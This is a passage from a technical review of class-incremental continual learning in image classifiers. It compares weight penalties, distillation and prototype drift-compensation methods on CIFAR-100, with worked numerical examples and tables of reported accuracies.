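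Researchers have found that, without replay, the network comes to represent old classes much like classes it has never seen. Late in training, the centred class means of the current task span a small subspace of the feature space, and the classification head relies on that subspace. On CIFAR-100, the means of old classes lost nearly all their component in this subspace shortly after a new task began. The means of future classes also had almost no component in it.

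Old classes can still differ in the remaining directions, where a probe may find the differences. According to their theory, training on the new task changes these differences only through weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. Each step multiplies the differences by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With the settings of their CIFAR-100 runs, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the differences would halve in about 69,000 steps, or between four and five tasks of the length they used. This is a rough estimate because the theory describes only the late phase of training.

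A small store of old images protected the features fairly well, but the head needed a far larger one. The features were still damaged. With 5% of old images stored, four tasks of 25 classes and a feature layer narrowed to ten numbers, shallow forgetting was 52.3 points and deep forgetting, the loss that would remain even with a perfect linear head, was 26.2.

*Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) examines individual patterns within the features using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a feature vector as a few active patterns out of many possible. After further training, many patterns from an old task appeared to have vanished. A linear map from the new features back to the old ones recovered a large share of them, so much of the change was a systematic shift rather than a loss. With plain fine-tuning on sequences of ten tasks, somewhat less could be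 recovered as the model trained on more tasks. These tests were also task-incremental, and fitting the map requires images from the old task.

### The cost of never seeing classes together

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues measured the third cause by training two versions of a replay method. The loss for the feature extractor compared all classes seen so far in one version, but compared each image's class only with others from the same task in the other. They then froze both extractors and retrained the heads on a balanced set covering every class.

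Learning features without separating classes from different tasks lowers accuracy even when all the data is stored, so that forgetting should not explain the loss. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, a version whose features were trained to separate classes across tasks scored 66.8%, while one whose features were trained only within each task scored 56.6%. With twenty tasks, the scores were 67.0% and 51.8%. Retraining the second version's head on all the data did not close this gap of 10 to 15 points. A strict learner, which stores no data, probably loses more because its head isn't trained to separate classes across tasks either.

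With 20 stored images per class and ten tasks, the two versions scored 40.6% and 34.8%. Missing comparisons thus accounted for less than half of the shortfall from 66.8%.

Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, argue that training on parts of the data separately hurts performance even when every part contains every class. They split CIFAR-100 randomly into four chunks and trained a network on one chunk after another. To rule out forgetting, they saved a copy of the feature extractor after each chunk, joined the features of all the copies and trained one probe on them. The probe did better than fine-tuning but worse than a network trained on all the data accumulated so far. They found the same gap on a set of larger photographs and when training without labels.

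The saved copies are an imperfect substitute for one network that never forgets, because they cannot combine their knowledge in a single set of weights. Hess and colleagues tested for this and found the effect minor. Their result suggests that perfect memory alone would not bring a sequential learner up to the level of joint training. They do not claim that this gap is as large as the damage from forgetting, and tests on random chunks of data are weak evidence of its size when each task has its own classes.

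### Is "forgetting" the right word?

Researchers disagree about what to call the loss when the features survive and only the head fails. Trivedi and Melwani describe it as a failure of access. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues go further and treat forgetting as a secondary problem for replay methods. However, the control experiment with the fifth task suggests that the features lose most of what a task taught them. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure forgetting in the features, and *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that they have introduced various measures.

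For a strict learner, "forgetting" is a fair name for the whole loss of ability on old classes, because the head's weights are part of what the network learned. Every recovery described above also relies on labelled images from the old task, which a strict learner does not have. Filus and colleagues similarly argue that information no linear head can read is, for practical purposes, forgotten. Whether the loss is in the head or the features still matters for choosing a remedy. Missing comparisons are not forgetting, because the network never learned those distinctions.

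### What simple repairs can and cannot fix

One fix is to mask absent classes in the loss, as *Universal Incremental Learning* does with every class outside the current task. This protects the old scores and stops the loss from pushing features away from the old classes' weights. A strict learner can build the mask from the labels in the current batch, as long as the batch contains at least two classes.

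In the worked example, masking keeps the cat score on the cat picture at 2.50, while the dog score reaches only 0.76 after three steps, so the network still classifies that picture correctly. But the dog picture now scores 2.00 for cat and 0.95 for dog, so the network classifies the dog as a cat. Masking has moved the error from the old class to the new one, because the loss doesn't require dog pictures to score higher for dog than for cat. Masking also doesn't stop the features from drifting as the network learns to tell dogs from trucks.

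Another repair deals with the size of the head's weights, which tend to be larger for recent classes. Normalising divides each score by the length of the class's weight vector:

$$\tilde z_c = \frac{w_c \cdot \phi(x)}{\lVert w_c \rVert}$$

After three steps of ordinary training in the example, normalising changes the cat picture's scores from 1.36 for cat and 1.63 for dog to 0.85 and 0.80, which restores the right answer. After a fourth step, the normalised scores are 0.79 for cat and 0.80 for dog, so the answer is wrong again. Normalising corrects the length of the cat weights, but training has also turned them away from the cat picture, and normalising doesn't change their direction.

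Combining the two repairs classifies both pictures correctly, since each class's weights then point at its own picture. Real training rarely works this well, because masking leaves the dog weights pointing toward features that separate dogs from trucks, such as fur, which don't help separate dogs from cats.

Changing the head's starting weights has had mixed results. Lanzillotta and colleagues initialized the weights of new classes to have the same average length as those of old ones, which stopped the steady growth of the class means but barely changed accuracy or forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues trained only the new task's head for up to five passes before training the whole network, which reduced forgetting. Their method needs a task boundary, and they tested it with a separate head for each task.

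| Repair | Biased head | Feature drift | Classes never compared | Allowed under both bans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking absent classes | Stops old scores being pushed down | Removes one source | Not fixed | Yes, using the labels in each batch |
| Normalising head weights | Corrects length, not direction | Not fixed | Not fixed | Yes |
| Retraining the head on old images | Fixed, given enough images | Not fixed | Fixed in the head, not in the features | No |
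| Class means on a frozen network | Avoided | Avoided | Compared at test time, with features not trained for it | Yes |

*Exemplar-Free Online Continual Learning* (He and Zhu, 2022) names biased head weights as one of the main reasons for forgetting and replaces the head with class means. With a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, this reached 41.6% final accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into twenty tasks. Accuracy rose to 43.4% when a trained head first picked the most likely class within each task and the class means then chose among those candidates, thereby inferring the task. This second method requires the learner to know which classes arrived together.

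## Do weight penalties and distillation hold on to old classes?

Weight penalties and distillation try to protect old classes without storing any of their images, by limiting changes to the network's weights and outputs respectively. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the two best-known penalties are about as accurate as fine-tuning, while distillation reaches about half the accuracy of joint training. Some recent variants do considerably better, but they still require a signal when each task ends.

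### Elastic weight consolidation

EWC trains on the first task in the ordinary way. When the task ends, it saves a copy of every weight and makes another pass through the task's images to estimate how much each weight mattered. During later tasks it adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss. In the version that van de Ven and colleagues tested, the loss during task K is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i^{(k)}\big(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i^{(k)}\big)^2$$

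Here $\hat\theta_i^{(k)}$ is the value of weight i at the end of task k, $F_i^{(k)}$ is its estimated importance for that task, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If λ is 1 and a weight has an importance of 4, moving it by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the loss. With an importance of 0.01, the same move adds only 0.00005.

The importance is an entry of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights:

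$$F_i^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x \in S_k}\sum_c p(c \mid x)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(c \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

$S_k$ is the set of training images for task k. EWC keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, one number per weight, so it ignores how weights act together.

EWC's saved copy of the weights and its importance estimate both depend on a task boundary. If the weights were saved halfway through a task, the penalty would pull the network back towards a half-trained state. If the estimate were left until the next task had begun, the images needed to compute it would no longer be available.

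### Synaptic intelligence

Synaptic intelligence (SI) estimates importance while the network trains, so it needs no extra pass. At each step it multiplies the change in a weight by the negative gradient of the loss, which approximates how much that change lowered the loss. It adds these products up over the task to get $\omega_i$. At the end of each task, it divides the total by the square of the distance the weight moved, $\Delta_i$, and adds the result to a running sum:

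$$\Omega_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{\omega_i^{(k)}}{\big(\Delta_i^{(k)}\big)^2+\xi}$$

The constant ξ, which van de Ven and colleagues set to 0.1, prevents division by zero. If a weight moved by 0.5 and lowered the loss by 0.2, its importance is 0.2/(0.5² + 0.1), or 0.57. If it moved as far but lowered the loss by only 0.01, its importance is 0.03.

SI then penalises $\Omega_i(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i)^2$, where $\hat\theta_i$ is the weight's value at the end of the latest task. Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018) point out in *Task-Free Continual Learning* that SI still needs task boundaries, because it keeps a running total during training but updates the penalty only when a task ends.

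### Learning without forgetting

LwF copies the whole network when a task ends. During the next task, each new image passes through both the frozen copy and the network in training, and the loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{old}} q_c(x)\log p_c(x)$$

where q comes from the copy and p from the current network. Both are softened probabilities, which come from dividing the scores by a temperature before applying softmax. Van de Ven and colleagues used a temperature of 2. Softening raises the small probabilities, so the network also preserves information about which classes the copy rated as unlikely but possible.

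The second term uses no old images. If the copy rates a new picture of a dog as mostly cat and slightly airplane, the term rewards the current network for rating the old classes the same way.

A learner can tell which classes are old by recording the labels it has seen. Copying the network on a fixed schedule would remove the need for task boundaries, but some copies would be made shortly after the task changes, when the network has already forgotten some of what it learned, and distilling from them would preserve the damage.

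### The comparison on CIFAR-100

Van de Ven and colleagues ran all these methods on the same ten-task test with the same network, whose frozen layers were pretrained on CIFAR-10. They used ten seeds and chose the strength of the EWC and SI penalties by grid search. The table gives mean final accuracy in percent.

| Method | Stored images per class | With task identity at test | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
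| Fine-tuning | 0 | 61.43 | 7.71 |
| EWC | 0 | 76.34 | 8.24 |
| SI | 0 | 74.84 | 8.10 |
| LwF | 0 | 78.59 | 25.57 |
| A-GEM | 100 | 73.30 | 20.38 |
| Plain replay | 100 | 76.43 | 37.57 |
| Joint training | all | 78.78 | 49.78 |

EWC beat fine-tuning by 15 points with task identity, so its penalty does preserve some earlier learning. The gap was only half a point without task identity, less than twice its standard error. LwF was three times as accurate as EWC but 12 points behind plain replay.

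A-GEM scored five points below LwF, even though it stores the same 100 images per class as plain replay. It uses them only to block updates that would raise the loss on old classes.

LwF's advantage almost disappeared on handwritten digits split into five tasks of two digits each. It scored 21.89%, compared with 21.20% for SI, 20.64% for EWC and 19.89% for fine-tuning. Joint training reached 98.17%.

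### Why protecting old decisions is not enough

Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, give a formal version of the argument about missing comparisons, as it applies to weight penalties. After the second task, the network classifies an old image x of class y correctly only if

$$w_y \cdot \phi(x) > w_c \cdot \phi(x) \quad \text{for every new class } c$$

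as well as for every other old class. During the first task, the weights $w_c$ for the new classes do not exist yet. During the second, the image x is no longer available. The learner can therefore never calculate both sides of the inequality, and a penalty based on the first task cannot enforce it.

Their smallest example has four images, each with two features:

| Class | Task | Features of its image | Weights |
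|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | (0, −2) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | 2 | (−3, −2) | (−1, 3) |

Within each task, the weights separate the two images correctly. Training on the second task leaves the weights for classes 0 and 1 unchanged, so the protection is perfect. Yet the image of class 0 scores 1 for its own class and 4 for class 3.

The classifier in this example does even worse than Lesort and colleagues describe. When all four classes compete, it gets every image wrong, including the new ones, because the second task compared class 2 only with class 3. With new weights of (0, −1.5) and (−1.5, −1), it would get all four images right without any change to the old weights. But the second task's data cannot rule out other weights that classify the new images correctly but the old ones incorrectly.

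The proof therefore shows only that a penalty cannot guarantee success. Lesort and colleagues conclude that a network trained with a penalty cannot learn to separate classes from different tasks, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports.

Ordinary cross-entropy training over all classes supplies half of the missing comparison, since each dog picture pushes the dog score above the cat score. But nothing limits how far the dog score rises on cat pictures. We can see this with the cat and dog pictures from the earlier worked example, leaving out the truck class. The two pictures' feature vectors have a dot product of 0.8, and the cat score starts at 2.5 on the cat picture and 2.0 on the dog picture. An infinitely strong penalty would freeze the airplane and cat weights, leaving only the new dog weights to train on the dog picture.

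The network classifies the dog picture correctly once that picture's dog score passes 2.0. The cat picture's dog score is always 80% as high, so the network starts misclassifying the cat as a dog once the dog picture's dog score passes 3.1. At that point, the network assigns the dog picture a 73% probability of being a dog. Training keeps raising that probability towards 100%, so the network ends up misclassifying the cat picture even though no old weight has changed.

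Lesort and colleagues also tested penalties on three tasks of ten classes each: handwritten digits, items of clothing and Japanese characters. EWC and another method that protects old weights clearly beat fine-tuning when the network was given the task identity, but did almost as poorly as fine-tuning when it had to classify images among all 30 classes. A version of EWC with a more detailed importance matrix did somewhat better but was unstable, and it was still far worse than replay with 100 images per class.

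The penalty strengths were tuned with task identity available and then reused without it, which may have worsened the penalties' results in the second case. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole failure, though, since van de Ven and colleagues also found it after a grid search.

### Why distillation does better

Distillation changes where training stops. In the same example, the old network gives the dog picture an 88% chance of being a cat and a 12% chance of being an airplane. If the airplane and cat weights can move again, and LwF's second term is added at a temperature of 1 and counts as much as the first, the loss is lowest when the new network gives the dog picture 50% for dog, 44% for cat and 6% for airplane.

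| | Cat score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat picture | 1.93 | 1.13 |
| Dog picture | 1.29 | 1.42 |

Both answers are now right. Distillation stops the dog probability at 50%, so the dog score never overtakes the cat score on the cat picture. But the margin on the dog picture is thin, and the model could easily classify a slightly different dog as a cat.

This mechanism depends on new images activating the features of old classes. This may partly explain why LwF did much better on CIFAR-100, where many classes resemble one another, than on digits. But van de Ven and colleagues also froze the convolutional layers for CIFAR-100 and trained the entire network on digits, so their results cannot separate the effect of class similarity from that of freezing the layers.

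LwF's accuracy also depends on its settings. Van de Ven and colleagues substantially improved it on CIFAR-100 by giving the distillation term less weight than an earlier implementation had. LwF scored much lower in the single-pass test described earlier, which is another reason not to treat 25.57% as typical.

LwF's partial success shows that a learner can partly prevent forgetting by limiting how confident it becomes in new classes, without seeing old images again. This is consistent with the argument about missing comparisons.

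### Can a penalty do without boundaries?

Online EWC sounds as if it should. It replaces the separate penalties for each task with one running importance, in which older estimates gradually fade:

$$\Omega_i^{(k)} = \gamma\,\Omega_i^{(k-1)} + F_i^{(k)}$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. This saves memory, but the update still happens once per task. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, measured a final accuracy of 17.45% for online EWC on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, compared with 10.62% for EWC and 9.91% for SI. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, so these scores are not directly comparable with those of van de Ven and colleagues.

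Aljundi and colleagues removed the boundary by watching the training loss. Their method builds on Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), a penalty that rates a weight by how much the network's outputs change when the weight does. It works as follows:

1. Keep the most recent losses in a short window, five in their face-recognition tests.
2. When both the mean and the variance of the window fall below set thresholds, treat the network as having learned the current material. Update the importance estimates and save the weights.
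3. Make no further update until the mean loss rises more than one standard deviation above its level at the last plateau, which suggests that the data has changed.
4. Wait for the next plateau and repeat.

The method averages all the importance estimates so far, because simply adding them up at frequent updates would make the penalty grow too large.

This method doesn't need task boundaries, but it does use replay. The learner keeps a buffer of up to 100 examples with the highest loss, trains on them again and uses them to estimate how important each weight is. In tests on recognising actors in a television series, the buffer clearly improved accuracy.

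Aljundi and colleagues tested face recognition and robot navigation and left class-incremental learning to future work. On a standard class-incremental stream, a change would be easy to detect because a new label appears. Deciding when the network has finished learning the new classes would be harder, especially if classes blend into one another and the loss never settles.

The Bayesian gradient descent of Zeno and colleagues avoids both the detector and the buffer. Instead of a single value, each weight has a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which describes how uncertain the learner is about the weight. At every step, the learner samples weights from these distributions, averages the resulting gradients and updates the mean:

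$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i - \eta\,\sigma_i^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right]$$

A second rule updates $\sigma_i$. Weights that are well determined by the data have a small $\sigma_i$ and change slowly, while uncertain weights can still change freely. The uncertainty serves the same purpose as EWC's importance, but the learner updates it continuously and doesn't need to save a separate copy of the weights.

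Lesort and colleagues' argument still applies because it does not depend on when or how the learner estimates importance. The weights for a new class also start out uncertain, so nothing stops them from producing high scores on old images.

Liu and Chang did not include Bayesian gradient descent or the plateau detector in their comparison, so their 17.45% for online EWC doesn't show what a penalty can score without task boundaries. MAS scored 23.41% in the same comparison, which suggests that Aljundi and colleagues chose a better starting point than EWC, but the version tested updates its importance estimates after each task.

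### Recent claims for penalties and distillation

Three recent papers report much higher scores without stored images. Liu and Chang propose EWC-DR, a small change to how EWC estimates each weight's importance. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse*, combine distillation with evenly spaced targets for the features. Vahedifar and Zhang (2025), in *No Forgetting Learning*, divide distillation into phases that train different parts of the network.

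| Method | Final accuracy on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks (%) | What it does at a task boundary |
|---|---|---|
| EWC-DR | 29.41 | Estimates importance and saves the weights |
| Progressive neural collapse, no buffer | 32.28 | Adds targets for the new classes and copies the old network |
| No Forgetting Learning (NFL) | 41.20 | Records the old network's outputs on the new images and starts a new series of training phases |
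| NFL+ | 53.70 | Does the same, and also trains a module that summarises the old features |

None of the four is boundary-free. Their training recipes differ too, so the table cannot rank them.

### Did EWC measure importance badly?

Liu and Chang trace EWC's poor results to images that the network already classifies confidently. In the form of EWC they analyse, the importance of the head's weights for class c is proportional to $(p_c-y_c)^2$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the correct class scores 8 and four other classes score 0. The correct class then has a probability of 0.9987, so this factor is about 0.000002 and EWC leaves the weights for that class almost unprotected.

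EWC-DR reverses the sign of every score only when it estimates importance. The reversal lowers the correct class's probability to almost zero, which raises its factor to nearly 1. Each wrong class has a factor of about 0.06.

Van de Ven and colleagues used a version of EWC that averages over the network's predicted labels. This changes the factor to $p_c(1-p_c)$, or 0.0013 in this example, which is much larger than 0.000002 but still small. Raising λ would strengthen the penalty for every image equally, so the few images that the network fits badly would still dominate the estimate.

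Reversing the scores can also protect the weights of wrong classes. If a wrong class scores −8 instead of 0, its reversed probability is nearly 1 and its weights get almost as much protection as those of the correct class. Liu and Chang criticise MAS for the same kind of unnecessary protection. The problem seems smaller on average, since over all the training images of one class, they measured an importance of 41.4 for that class's weights and at most 11.1 for the four other classes they list.

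Averaged over three runs, EWC-DR scored 46.89% with five equal tasks, 29.41% with ten and 18.00% with twenty. With ten tasks, it beat EWC by 19 points. This is good evidence that van de Ven and colleagues went too far in concluding that weight penalties fail almost completely in class-incremental learning. The result is consistent with the proof, which rules out only a guarantee.

EWC-DR finished at 44.88% when it learned 50 classes first and the rest in ten groups of five. That is only about 10 points more than the roughly 35% a learner can score by stopping after such a first task.

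Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, finds the same weakness in EWC with any differentiable loss, not just in classification. The paper corrects it by dividing each image's contribution to the estimate of weight importance by the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's output, so that well-learned and badly learned images count about equally. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings of objects, this raised accuracy over EWC by 2.00 points (95% interval 0.93 to 3.07). Wiest's variants also outperformed EWC-DR. They still need task boundaries, because they compute importance after the earlier tasks are complete.

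### Evenly spaced targets for the features

When a network trains for long enough on a fixed set of classes, the features of each class tend to bunch tightly around their mean, and the means tend to spread out evenly. This is neural collapse. For K classes, the evenly spaced directions are unit vectors with

$$e_j \cdot e_k = -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad \text{for } j \ne k$$

Wang and colleagues use these directions as targets. After the first task, their method finds the evenly spaced set closest to the network's learned class means. Before each later task, it adds a direction for every new class and adjusts the old ones to keep the spacing even. Training then adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss. One pulls each image's features towards the target for its class, and the other keeps them close to the features from a copy of the previous network. At test time, the classifier picks the class whose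 target is closest in direction to the image's features.

Adding classes moves the old targets, and a learner without old images cannot retrain the old classes to match. The construction keeps this movement small. According to its formula, each old target turns by about 13 degrees when the number of classes grows from 10 to 20, and by about 2 degrees when it grows from 90 to 100.

Without stored images, the method reached 32.28% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 30.48% and 26.06% for two methods based on contrastive learning, which trains features by comparing pairs of images. Its forgetting was still 45.92 points, which implies that peak accuracy on each task averaged about 74%. Distillation seems essential to the method. In a test with 500 stored images, removing it lowered final accuracy from 48.94% to 19.96%, while removing the pull towards the targets lowered it to 23.22%. Wang and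 colleagues list the need for clear task boundaries as a limitation.

### No Forgetting Learning

NFL starts from LwF's idea but does not train the whole network at once. When a new task arrives, it records the old network's outputs on the new images, then trains in three phases:

1. Train only the part of the head for the new classes, with everything else frozen.
2. Freeze that part and train the feature extractor and the rest of the head, using distillation to preserve the old outputs.
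3. Train everything together, with distillation towards two sets of outputs. One comes from the original network and the other from the old head applied to the features after phase 2.

The order is meant to keep an untrained head from sending large, noisy gradients into the feature extractor. NFL+ adds an autoencoder, a small network that compresses and then reconstructs the features, to identify which aspects of the old features to preserve. It also adds a correction for the bias towards new classes.

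The reported 53.70% for NFL+ would be remarkable for a method that stores no images, but there are reasons for caution. The replay baselines look weak. Vahedifar and Zhang report 21.50% for iCaRL with 2,000 stored images, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 33.25% with only 500. Vahedifar and Zhang also split the data 70/20/10 into training, testing and validation sets instead of using the standard test set.

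The paper's figures for forgetting are also inconsistent. The text gives NFL+ a backward transfer of −0.05, but the table gives −38.73. The table is almost certainly right. Adding nine-tenths of 38.73 to the final accuracy gives an average accuracy of 88.6% just after each task is learned, which fits the 85% to 92% reported for newly learned tasks. NFL+ therefore learns each task to high accuracy but later forgets a great deal.

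They also chose all settings using only the first task, which is uninformative about both the balance between the two distillation targets and the strength of EWC's penalty.

NFL needs task identity during training to apply each part of the loss to the right classes. Adapting it to a stream without boundaries would also be harder than adapting LwF, because its phases require repeated access to all of the new task's data. When Vahedifar and Zhang merged the phases into one, performance fell to about the level of LwF.

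## What do the strongest replay-free methods use task boundaries for?

The most accurate recent methods that store no images keep training the feature extractor and try to correct for the resulting drift in features. They store a prototype for each class, often with a covariance matrix, and after each task they move the old prototypes to where the old classes now lie. With networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, the best of these methods reach 50% to 58% accuracy. A second group, which gives each task its own part of the network and infers the task at test time, has reached up to 65%. Both groups rely on task boundaries at nearly every step.

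### How a prototype goes stale

Let $f_{t-1}$ be the feature extractor at the end of task t − 1 and $f_t$ the extractor after task t. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* defines the drift of an old class c, whose training images were $D_c$, as

$$\Delta_c^t = \mu_c^t - \mu_c^{t-1}, \qquad \mu_c^t = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} f_t(x)$$

The learner stored $\mu_c^{t-1}$ but cannot calculate $\mu_c^t$, because the images in $D_c$ are gone.

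In this invented example with two features, training on dogs and trucks rotates the whole feature space by about 37 degrees:

| Class | Mean features before the task | Mean features after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (old) | (5, 0) | (4, 3) |
| Dog (new) | (5, 2.5) | (2.5, 5) |
| Truck (new) | (0, −5) | (3, −4) |

A typical cat picture now has the features (4, 3). This is 3.2 from the stored cat prototype at (5, 0) but only 2.5 from the new dog prototype, so a nearest-mean classifier labels the picture a dog. The features still separate cats from dogs, and a corrected prototype would restore the right answer.

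In *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024) measured how much forgetting arises this way. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks with LwF, then recalculated the old prototypes from the old training images. This recovered a major part of the accuracy lost on the first three tasks, and they concluded that the network had forgotten very few of the features that mattered. That conclusion is too strong for networks in general, because LwF was limiting the drift and the recovered accuracy partly reflects general features that the network would have had without training on those tasks. In the control experiment with plain fine-tuning, described earlier, features lost nearly everything they had gained from a particular task.

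### Estimating the drift from new images

The learner can pass each new image through both the old and the new extractor and see how far it moved. Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, assume that an old class moved in the same way as the new images that lay near it. Semantic drift compensation (SDC) adds a weighted average of those movements to the old prototype:

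$$\hat\Delta_c = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\big(f_t(x_i)-f_{t-1}(x_i)\big)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-\lVert f_{t-1}(x_i)-\mu_c^{t-1}\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

In the example, dogs lay much closer to cats than trucks did, so with σ = 2 dogs get almost all the weight. Dogs moved by (−2.5, 2.5), which puts the corrected cat prototype at about (2.5, 2.5). This is 1.6 from the cat picture, close enough to classify it correctly. The remaining error comes from treating a rotation as a shift. Gomez-Villa and colleagues demonstrate this weakness with similar two-dimensional examples.

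Adversarial drift compensation (ADC) tries to create better stand-ins by altering the pixels of new images in small steps, each chosen to bring the images' features in the old network closer to an old prototype. It then measures how far the altered images' features move between the old network and the new one, and shifts the prototype by the average movement. An altered dog picture would start near (5, 0), so its movement should be closer to a real cat's. This isn't guaranteed, because a picture with cat-like features in the old network may not have them in the new one.

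Learnable drift compensation (LDC), the method of Gomez-Villa and colleagues, fits a map p from old features to new ones by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert p(f_{t-1}(x_i)) - f_t(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

and then applies p to every old prototype. In the example, the dog and truck means determine the linear map exactly, and it sends (5, 0) to (4, 3). Real drift doesn't follow a single linear map, and new images say little about directions in which they barely vary.

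AdaGauss moves covariances as well as means. If the map is a matrix $A$, a covariance $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. The classifier can then account for each class's spread when it compares distances. AdaGauss also adds a loss that stops the features from collapsing into a few directions, because a collapsed covariance matrix cannot be inverted.

Elastic feature consolidation (EFC) limits the drift before correcting it. It uses training images to estimate which feature directions the old classifier is sensitive to, and penalises movement along them. Afterwards, it shifts the prototypes by a weighted average, much as SDC does. Its 2025 successor, EFC++, keeps this penalty and adds a step that rebalances the prototypes.

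### Training on invented features

Prototype rehearsal uses the stored means as training data. PASS (2021) adds Gaussian noise to each old prototype and trains the classifier on the resulting vectors alongside the features of new images. The cat output therefore keeps receiving vectors labelled "cat" after the cat pictures are gone. PASS scores only 30.8% on CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks. *DiAPR* (Gao, Zhao and Fu, 2026) reports 49.0% for PASS when the stream begins with 50 classes, which is much easier.

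*Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, by Hongye Xu and Bartosz Krawczyk, argues that PASS and its successors choose their samples poorly. Gaussian noise puts most samples near the old prototype, where the classifier makes few mistakes, and too few near the border with other classes. Drawing more samples doesn't help. On Tiny ImageNet split into 20 tasks, going from 64 to 256 samples per batch changed final accuracy from 28.4% to 27.2%.

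Xu and Krawczyk instead place each new vector on the line between an old prototype p and the nearest feature vector e from another class:

$$\tilde x = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)e, \qquad \tfrac12 < \lambda < 1$$

The vector keeps the old class's label, and λ keeps it closer to p than to e. The method also gives old classes extra weight in the loss and reduces that weight as the classes age. Together these changes raised EFC's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 43.5% to 46.9% with ten tasks, and from 32.4% to 34.9% with twenty. The method still corrects its prototypes for drift, so the result doesn't show that rehearsal can replace drift correction.

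### Two advances from 2026

The usual recipe fits the drift map only after training on a task has finished. In BiCyc, the method of *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (also by Xu and Krawczyk), two maps train alongside the feature extractor. D predicts old features from new ones and A predicts new features from old ones:

$$L_{\text{bi}} = \lVert D(z_{\text{new}})-z_{\text{old}}\rVert^2 + \lVert A(z_{\text{old}})-z_{\text{new}}\rVert^2$$

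The first term restrains the extractor, as distillation does. The second term trains only A, so the extractor can keep changing while A follows it. Another loss penalises the two maps when applying one after the other does not return the original features. Adding both losses to AdaGauss raised final accuracy from 46.8% to 50.6% with ten tasks, and the first loss alone accounted for 2.6 of those 3.8 points.

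Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance*, mainly restrict the movements that could change a decision between old classes. For old classes i and j, the difference between their scores stays the same if

$$(w_i-w_j)\cdot\big(f_t(x)-f_{t-1}(x)\big)=0$$

With K old classes, these differences between weight vectors span at most K − 1 directions. At the start of the tenth task of CIFAR-100, they span at most 89 of the network's 512 feature directions. Decision-preserving regularisation (DPR) penalises movement along these directions fifty times as strongly as movement along the others. After the task, it fits a linear map and a shift in one calculation, uses them to update the old classes' means and covariances, and retrains the head on vectors drawn from the updated distributions.

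Replacing the chosen directions with the same number of random ones lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 51.0% to 46.4%. Leaving the old statistics uncorrected lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, averaged over five runs. The DPR scores come from Zhu and colleagues, the boundary-sampling scores from *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, and the rest from *Two-Way Is Better Than One*.

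| Method | 10 tasks (%) | 20 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PASS | 30.8 | 17.6 |
| LwF | 31.9 | 17.6 |
| SDC | 40.6 | 32.3 |
| EFC | 43.5 | 32.4 |
| LDC | 45.4 | 35.5 |
| ADC | 46.5 | 35.1 |
| AdaGauss | 46.8 | 37.9 |
| Prototype rehearsal with boundary sampling | 46.9 | 34.9 |
| BiCyc | 50.6 | 41.5 |
| DPR | 51.3 | 41.2 |

DPR and BiCyc are too close to rank on CIFAR-100, since both scores have standard deviations of about one point. DPR leads more clearly on larger images, scoring 58.9% against BiCyc's 52.7% on 100 ImageNet classes split into ten tasks.

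Results conflict on whether drift correction should use a linear or a nonlinear map. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that a linear map worked best for LDC, but replacing BiCyc's small neural networks with linear maps lowered its score by 3.5 points with ten tasks. DPR's linear map did at least as well as BiCyc's nonlinear ones, though DPR's penalty may have made the drift simpler.

### Does pseudo-replay break the ban on replay?

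*Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning*, by Hiroto Honda, trains the network on images altered as in ADC. At the start of each task, it finds the 200 new images whose features lie closest to each old prototype. During training, it repeatedly alters these images so that the old network places them near that prototype, and uses distillation to keep the new network's outputs on them close to the old network's. After the task, it uses altered images again to correct the means and covariances.

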